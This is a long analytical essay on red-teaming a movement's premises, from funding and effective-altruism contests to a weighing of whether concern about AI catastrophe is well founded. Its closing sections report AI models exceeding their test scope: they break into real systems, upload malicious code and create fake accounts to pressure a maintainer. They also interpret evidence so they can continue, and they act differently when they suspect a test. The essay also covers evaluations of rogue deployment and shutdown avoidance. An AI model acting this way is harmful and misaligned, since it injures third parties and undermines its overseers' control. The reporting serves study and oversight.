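Fischer warns that people who judge a past project by its outcome may apply standards that nobody had at the time. The evidence available to CIFAR in 2004 was fairly encouraging. Backpropagation had answered the main objection of 1969, and the networks that read cheques showed the method worked on a real task. Brains were evidence that large networks of simple units can learn to see. Computers were getting faster every year, which would help a method that needed a lot of computation. Hinton also had an excellent record, and the programme was cheap. If the networks had remained mediocre, CIFAR would have lost little and still supported some good scientists.

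The size and timing of the success depended more on luck. The winning program in 2012 needed more than a million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's team had collected for other reasons, and fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. It did not use the layer-by-layer training that had caused the excitement in 2006. CIFAR had backed the right people and general approach, but not the method that won.

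Neural networks might have succeeded without CIFAR. In 2011 a Swiss team under Jürgen Schmidhuber, working outside the programme, used graphics chips to train a network that recognised traffic signs better than people did. CIFAR's programme probably made this success come sooner and trained many of the people who brought it about, so it may still have been worth far more than it cost.

So CIFAR had good reasons for a small bet, and would have had them even if the bet had failed. It had much less reason to expect the research to transform computing within a decade, and a funder who staked everything on that in 2004 would have been reckless. One success can't show whether CIFAR is unusually good at choosing long shots. To judge that, we would have to compare this programme with others it chose on similar grounds, including those that few people now remember.

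## Does red-teaming one's own premises work?

In red-teaming, people look for the strongest case against their own side's plan or premise. A funder may need decades to learn whether it chooses long shots well, but it can pay someone to red-team an idea before backing it. The method is cheap and sounds rigorous, but few researchers have tested it, and most of their tests concern plans rather than premises.

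People find it much easier to accept criticism of a plan than criticism of a premise. Suppose a charity treats children for parasitic worms because it expects the treatment to raise their incomes as adults. If a critic shows that the benefit fades sooner than the charity assumed, the staff can move some money to another programme and feel pleased to have improved. But they may have to accept that years of their work achieved little if the critic shows that the treatment never raised incomes at all.

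Few people are in a good position to criticise a movement's central premise. Insiders know the arguments best, but they may lose friends and income if their criticism succeeds, and outsiders rarely bother to criticise it.

Even insiders who are willing to argue against their own premises can find it hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested writing a "hypothetical apostasy", the strongest case one can make against one's own strongest beliefs. Ben Kuhn, a committed effective altruist, set out to write one in *A critique of effective altruism* (2013). When readers pointed out that it was not really an apostasy, Kuhn explained that more moderate criticisms had seemed more plausible and more productive. He may have been right, but someone who believed a false premise would probably also have preferred moderate criticisms for those reasons.

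### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The traditional way to guarantee criticism is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group regardless of personal belief. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and read several other people's arguments, all of which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

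Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had read a devil's advocate's arguments mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent more effectively prompted people to consider other possibilities.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's effect depends on what the group knows about the advocate's real opinion. The group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. A sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of these three advocates. Apparently even someone who believes the assigned position loses influence by presenting it as a role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision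 Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers, who made decisions in groups of three. Groups that have settled on an option tend to look for information that supports it. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

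Appointed critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions.

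The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Members of a committed group have a stronger motive to dismiss an objection, and they have an excuse to do so if they know the critic doesn't believe it. A funder who just wants to hear the best objections may therefore get more from a devil's advocate than the group does.

### Imagining failure and comparing hypotheses

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The claim rests on experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. That result does not show that the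 extra reasons were correct.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010 by asking 178 people to assess a flu epidemic plan. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. That helps an overconfident team, but the result doesn't show whether a premortem would lower confidence in a sound plan just as much.

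A premortem also tends to uncover problems with the plan. A group that fears a disaster will probably imagine acting too late, and is less likely to imagine learning that there was never any danger. To test the premise, its members could imagine that ten years have passed and they all agree they were wrong about the problem itself, though this version seems to be untested.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This should stop people from collecting support for their favourite explanation.

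In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained analysts'. The researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent with two simple calculations, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced bias only among those with no experience of intelligence work.

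One likely weakness of the basic method is that it counts the evidence against each explanation without properly weighing it. A fact that would be almost impossible if an explanation were true can count the same as one that would be only somewhat unlikely. The method also doesn't account for base rates.

### Letting opponents design the test

In an adversarial collaboration, critics who sincerely disagree help design the test. One of the most ambitious, published in *Nature* in April 2025, compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts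 of a system are bound together by cause and effect. Its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral researchers ran the experiments. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
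|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex is essential | The back of the brain is enough | The back held more; the front held some details but not others |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | As long as the picture is visible | It lasted at the back; the second burst at the front was mostly missing |
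| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Front and back did; the lasting synchrony at the back was missing |

Each theory therefore failed at least one test its own supporters had accepted, but the leading supporters of both kept their views. Defenders of the workspace theory suggested participants might have stopped paying attention before the picture disappeared. Defenders of integrated information theory could point out that the implanted electrodes covered only part of the brain. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who promoted adversarial collaboration, used to joke that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away an unwelcome result. A similar exercise between people who disagreed about the risk from AI also changed few minds.

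The test also did little to resolve the deepest disagreement. In September 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued, among other things, that the experiments had not tested the theory's core claims. That objection has some merit, because a prediction about where brain activity occurs can succeed or fail without showing what consciousness is.

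Even so, the collaboration left a public record of what each side had expected, so readers can see which explanations the supporters offered only after they knew the results.

### GiveWell pays its critics

GiveWell attaches numbers to its conclusions, so outsiders can see how much those conclusions change in response to criticism. In July 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness, challenged GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming. GiveWell had assumed that the gain in income stayed constant for 40 years. But the Kenyan experiment behind the estimate had followed up treated children after about 10, 15 and 20 years, and the gain shrank from one follow-up to the next. McGuire and colleagues calculated that it fell by about 12 per cent a year, which would reduce the estimated total benefit by 60 per cent.

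GiveWell's staff already knew about the decline, but had never publicly explained why they ignored it. They now agreed that they had given it too little weight, though they disputed the size of the correction. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, describes the change they eventually made in April 2023. Cohen recalculated GiveWell's heavy discount for relying on a single experiment separately for each follow-up, which gave income gains of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 per cent. On this reading, the total benefit was 0.093 (measured in the logarithm of income), compared with 0.115 if the gains stayed constant. Cohen gave the two readings equal weight:

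0.5 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.093 = 0.104.

The new estimate is about 10 per cent below the old one. It would have fallen by 19 per cent if Cohen had fully accepted that the gains decline, and Cohen calls the choice of weights highly subjective. Both sides have changed their views, since McGuire and colleagues now think a reduction of 10 to 30 per cent is reasonable.

The Happier Lives Institute's deworming critique helped inspire a GiveWell contest. *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand, 2022) offered $20,000 for the best entry. GiveWell received 49 entries and paid out almost $100,000, plus $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for its critique.

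Two entries shared first place. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present suggested corrections to the estimate for a programme providing chlorine dispensers for drinking water, and Arjmand expected the estimate to change by 5 to 10 per cent. Noah Haber argued that GiveWell was vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. GiveWell replied a year later, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, that its sceptical adjustments already dealt with most of the problem. It promised to make them more consistently and to check more often how much its results depend on particular assumptions. Arjmand did not expect the contest to add or remove any recommended charity.

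Michael Plant, one of the deworming critics, complained that GiveWell was asking people to check its working rather than change its mind. The rules excluded proposals for different programmes, and seemed to exclude Plant's argument that GiveWell should measure happiness. Arjmand answered that narrow criticisms were easier to compare and could still affect grants due at the end of the year. This was a fair reason for the limits, but the limits also protected GiveWell's basic method from challenge.

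GiveWell's own staff had a larger measurable effect. In 2023 they red-teamed its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten subjects that needed more work. They predicted that dealing with these would lead to $5 million to $40 million in new grants the next year and prevent grants worth a similar amount. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, from December 2025, puts the actual figures at about $37 million and $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the difference came from comparing several sources of data on disease instead of relying on one.

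Some large corrections changed no grants. GiveWell's staff had assumed that only 5 to 10 per cent of young children would have a mosquito net without the campaigns GiveWell pays for. They now think 25 to 30 per cent would use one. That makes the campaigns 20 to 25 per cent less cost-effective, but still good enough to fund.

These figures are GiveWell's own rough guesses about what it would otherwise have done. They concern how to divide money among health programmes, so staff could expect to keep their jobs whatever they found. That probably made it easier to be honest, but it also means the figures are little evidence of how staff would treat a challenge to GiveWell's existence.

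GiveWell has also tried using AI models as critics. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that about 85 per cent of the models' criticisms were mistaken or unlikely to matter, and some cited evidence that did not exist. By December 2025 the staff's impression was that about 30 per cent were relevant, and models have improved a lot since then. The models were most helpful on subjects GiveWell had studied little, and a full review took only about 75 minutes of staff time. An AI model has no friends or career in the movement to protect, but the staff still decide which of its objections to pursue.

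### A contest to criticise effective altruism

A broader contest in 2022 invited criticism of effective altruism as a whole. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 in prizes, plus a possible special prize of another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course significantly. The contest received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them, but nobody won the special prize.

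The top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's calculations, a review of an influential forecast about AI, and a new approach to the ethics of creating people. One runner-up estimated that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its health grants. Another, the scientist Michael Nielsen, described "EA judo", in which effective altruists answer outside criticism by saying it only shows how to do effective altruism better.

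The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the contest's rules favoured mild criticism. He listed 21 assumptions that the contest seemed to take for granted, including utilitarianism and the idea that people should plan their lives around their impact. The organisers wanted constructive entries, and Mowshowitz considers asking for constructive criticism a common way to silence people who see a problem but have no solution. The organisers also said that a "critical" entry could conclude that the original work was broadly correct.

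The organisers had better intentions than this suggests. They ran the contest because they thought there was too little good criticism and feared that the movement was becoming too deferential. They said that entries could simply point out a mistake, and that broad criticisms of the movement were welcome. At least two people read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. Mowshowitz's essay won $1,000, though many of the judges disagreed with it.

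One judge, who read 170 entries, argued that fundamental criticism takes years to change anyone's mind, so readers shouldn't expect to recognise it among the winners immediately. That may well be true, but if so, it is hard to tell whether the contest worked.

In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), Scott Alexander questions whether sweeping criticism is the hardest to accept. He observes that psychiatrists at a conference will happily agree that their whole field is racist and blind to the evils of capitalism. He found an essay on criminal justice more informative because he couldn't have predicted its conclusion. So a useful attack on a premise has to be as specific as an attack on a plan. It should identify the step in the argument that fails and the grants that funders shouldn't make if it does.

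The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. No winning entry focused on FTX, though one essay that narrowly missed a prize argued that relying on Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a conflict of interest. When the organisers announced the winners, a reader asked why nobody had examined where his money came from. FTX collapsed about six weeks later, in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after that.

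The contest cannot fairly be blamed for missing the fraud, because professional investors missed it too and no essayist could see the company's accounts. But anyone could see that the movement depended heavily on one donor in a risky industry. Vaintrob and colleagues warned entrants against criticising a specific person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking them first. This was a sensible precaution against personal attacks, but it also discouraged questions about the donor, who posed the greatest risk to the movement that year.

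### Designing a red team

No experiment has compared ways of red-teaming a movement's premise, so the evidence for any design is indirect. Surviving criticism is only weak evidence for an idea unless the critics would probably have reported a fatal flaw if there were one.

Suppose independent critics report a fatal flaw in 60 per cent of false premises and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of true ones. Surviving their review has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises a premise's chance of being true from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. Now suppose the critics' jobs depend on the premise, and they report a fatal flaw in only 10 per cent of false premises and 2 per cent of true ones. Surviving their review has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises the chance only to 11 per cent. But if these critics report a fatal flaw, the funder should take it almost as seriously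 as one reported by the independent critics, because they are five times as likely to report a flaw in a false premise as in a true one, compared with six times for the independent critics.

A funder should therefore choose critics whose income does not depend on the answer. The Happier Lives Institute could publish its deworming critique without GiveWell's approval. Nemeth's experiments also suggest hiring people who already doubt the premise. Paying them a fixed fee, whatever they conclude, would let them express that doubt. Prizes are less suitable because critics have to guess what the judges will like. Paying only for flaws would encourage people to exaggerate them, which is a good reason for the rule that let contest entries conclude the original work was right. A funder could also check the critics by secretly planting an error for them to find, as LIGO did with its false signals.

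The group should write down in advance what would make it stop. These conditions may not change supporters' minds, since the consciousness researchers could explain away failed predictions they had agreed to beforehand. But they allow a funder to act without waiting for supporters to be persuaded. For example, a grant might end if two independent laboratories fail to find the predicted effect by a certain date. The conditions should be settled early because, according to Bénabou, people who sincerely want honest warnings today may all prefer to ignore them once the bad news arrives.

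Someone should also be obliged to respond to the criticisms. After GiveWell's contest, one researcher read all 49 entries, picked out 100 suggestions and recorded whether the staff planned to act on each. The organisers of the effective altruism contest hoped to discuss the winning entries with the people concerned, but the criticised organisations had not promised to answer. One winner's case is a good model. He had sent a critique privately to the organisation it concerned, and the organisers encouraged him to publish it if the organisation had not dealt with its main claims within 12 months.

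Finally, the group should keep a public record of what changed. GiveWell publishes a dated list of its mistakes, including an undisclosed social relationship between its staff and the staff of a charity it recommended. In its report on the 2023 red-teaming, GiveWell also scores progress on each problem from 0 to 10, and some scores are as low as 4. If a record like this shows many corrected estimates but no abandoned premise, the premises may be sound, or nobody may have seriously tested them. To tell which, a funder can check whether the group asked any of the critics if the work should continue at all.

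## Is concern about AI catastrophe a well-founded bet or a motivated belief?

GiveWell can eventually measure whether its health programmes work. The premise that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, is much harder to check. Open Philanthropy and other funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that premise, and many of the people they support have built careers and friendships around it. Unlike with N-rays or continental drift, we don't yet know whether the idea is right.

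The usual argument has four steps. Companies will probably build AI systems that are much more capable than people. Companies train these systems instead of writing their goals directly, so a system may learn goals that nobody intended. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and being switched off would keep a system from achieving most goals. A capable enough system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to take control from people, and might succeed. Someone can accept the first three steps and still doubt the last.

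### From a small circle to governments

Concern about AI catastrophe is older than the community that now promotes it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines were bringing the catastrophe of their dominance "nearer and nearer". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded a small institute to speed up the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but he soon decided that superintelligence would probably be fatal. He helped found LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument developed. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider audience.

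Some people took the warnings as a reason to build the technology first. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the warnings inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. According to the magazine Arc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI.

The idea reached governments in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had kept neural network research going. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace what followed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in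 a speech that September. The next year Bengio became chair of a group drafting European rules for AI, and California's legislature passed a safety bill that the Center had helped write, but the governor vetoed it.

This spread is weak evidence that the idea is true. Von der Leyen was repeating the scientists' opinion, so her agreement adds almost no evidence. Hinton's and Bengio's views count for more, because they understand the technology and had little to gain from criticising their life's work. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the fear is misplaced. Being good at designing neural networks also doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies will use them. And AI was becoming more impressive, which would have drawn attention to the warnings whether or not they were right.

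### Does it work like a religion?

Some critics think the belief resembles older prophecies of the apocalypse. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares the feared catastrophe with those prophesied in earlier ages, and treats it as an expression of ancient anxieties that is of little use for making policy. Religion News Service points out that predicting the end of the world can be reassuring, because believers feel they are on the side of the power that will bring it about. This fits Kruglanski's theory that people look for causes that make them significant, since few causes offer more significance than saving humanity.

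Comparing AI catastrophe to biblical prophecy may help explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Nuclear war also resembles biblical prophecy, and it is a real danger. If the belief worked like a faith, we would expect its holders to ignore arguments against it. But in a 2023 study described below, six of eleven worried experts lowered their estimates of the risk within eight weeks.

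A more serious charge is that the belief is a closed worldview, in which every observation confirms what its holders already think. The Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* discusses the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent, and Soares puts it above 95 per cent. The essay also calls the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt, a worldview. Its author found both views persuasive but had trouble keeping them in mind at the same time.

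*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and theory instead of evidence. The criticism is strongest when supporters treat a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance. They also think the chance of AI models attacking real computer systems during tests is 90 per cent if a catastrophe is coming and 60 per cent if it isn't. Seeing an attack should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20 per cent to about 27, and seeing no attack should lower it from 20 to about 6. Anyone who would raise the estimate after an attack but leave it unchanged after seeing none is making a mistake.

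Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative growth models and calculations of tipping points. They also found that few papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. This is fair criticism of those papers, but the review left out blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues say dominate the debate. They also searched for papers in September 2024, before some of the most relevant experiments.

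The community's separation from universities makes these faults harder to correct. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. A student can now read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who believe in it, win a fellowship from a sympathetic funder and publish for readers who already agree. Students who find the argument unconvincing mostly work on something else, so the number of convinced researchers is poor evidence for it, as it was with the twelve supporters of a neglected idea. Cold fusion had its own meetings and journals too, but AI safety researchers also work inside the companies that build the technology, where they can test some of their claims on the most advanced models.

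### Who gains from which answer?

Everyone who knows much about the subject has something to gain from a particular answer. Safety researchers need the risk to be large enough to justify their grants. Academics who study AI's present harms, such as its use in policing, compete with them for attention and money. Companies can profit from describing their products as dangerous, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* sums up this view of OpenAI as "The paranoia is the marketing." Marketing may explain some of Altman's remarks, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky wants to shut the industry down.

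AI companies also profit from calling the risk low. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. That summer it had admitted that its models had broken into real computer systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's list of the company's self-interested decisions. The list includes a letter to Congress that blamed these incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on "misaligned goals". Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. The list also includes its decision to drop a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

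Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as supporting a California safety law and blocking many questions about biology. He added, correctly, that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. We learn little from guessing at motives, because a company may warn of danger to advertise itself or deny the danger to protect its sales.

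Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. His job depends on there being a problem, yet in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he wrote that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Similarly, a company's admission that its safety tests missed something is more credible than its assurance that they work.

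### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasting tournaments can compare people who are worried about AI with people who are not, using questions with definite answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In the tournament's first report, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters.

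By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results of four AI tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
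| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

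The experts and the other group were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the existing trend. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

All the correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks were close to zero, so we can't settle the argument by trusting whoever has forecast best so far. However, 38 questions over three years are a limited test of anyone's views about 2100.

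The sample was also biased. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the tournament. The experts' higher estimates may partly reflect who agreed to take part. The superforecasters had a different bias, because they had earned their title by answering short-range questions, where forecasting no dramatic change is usually correct.

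### Eight weeks of argument

The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded both the study and much of the worried side's research. Because participants were chosen this way, the study is a poor guide to what experts in general think, but it can still help explain why two groups that strongly disagree don't persuade each other.

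Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31. They read, argued and held video calls, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, an argument the sceptics had not made.

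The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger question. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

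A sceptic can learn a lot from a crux without coming close to the other side. The study gives the example of a sceptic who starts with an estimate of 1 per cent and thinks some alarming event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic moves to 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, to 0.4 per cent. The event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20 per cent.

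Much of the disagreement was about which past cases to compare AI with. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are accurate, but neither group could show that its comparison was the right one. The worried group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world.

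Despite their different headline numbers, both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

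### Has the crux been met?

The crux about dangerous abilities had not clearly been met by December 2026. The closest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. That falls short of the crux, because the agents would probably not have avoided shutdown for long.

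Models have improved since then, but in October METR still thought that the main reason to consider Anthropic's July models safe was their limited abilities. This suggests that those models had not met the crux either. The question remains open until 2030.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

Open Philanthropy also paid people to challenge its views. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays on how soon human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe through loss of control. The judges' own estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe ranged from about 5 to 50 per cent, assuming human-level AI arrived by 2070.

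Most of the six winning essays argued for less worry. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or dead within a few decades, people would save less and interest rates would be much higher. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution does not show that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Another winner put the chance of models learning by default to deceive their trainers below 1 per cent, and another used reference classes to estimate a low risk of takeover.

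Paying for such essays was a real attempt to test the premise, and the judges evidently rewarded arguments they found uncomfortable, but it is hard to find anything that changed as a result. Open Philanthropy said that the judges did not endorse all the winners' conclusions, and it spent more on AI safety in the following years, perhaps with good reason, since AI was improving quickly. But it published no revised estimate, so outsiders could not see what its critics had achieved, the way they could when GiveWell published its deworming estimate before and after the criticism.

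### When models attacked real systems

The sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for real-world demonstrations, and in 2026 they got some. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

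In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When this failed, it found a free email service and uploaded malicious code to a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

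Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and said it should not have relied so much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The new explanation is more believable because experiments support it and because it is worse for the company.

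The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

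*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's training.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the first incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic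 and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

### What outside reviewers concluded

In August, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

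This agreement offers limited reassurance, because if safety depends mainly on models' lack of ability, it will weaken as they improve. The review was also fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,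 saying it could help competitors.

### What each side had predicted

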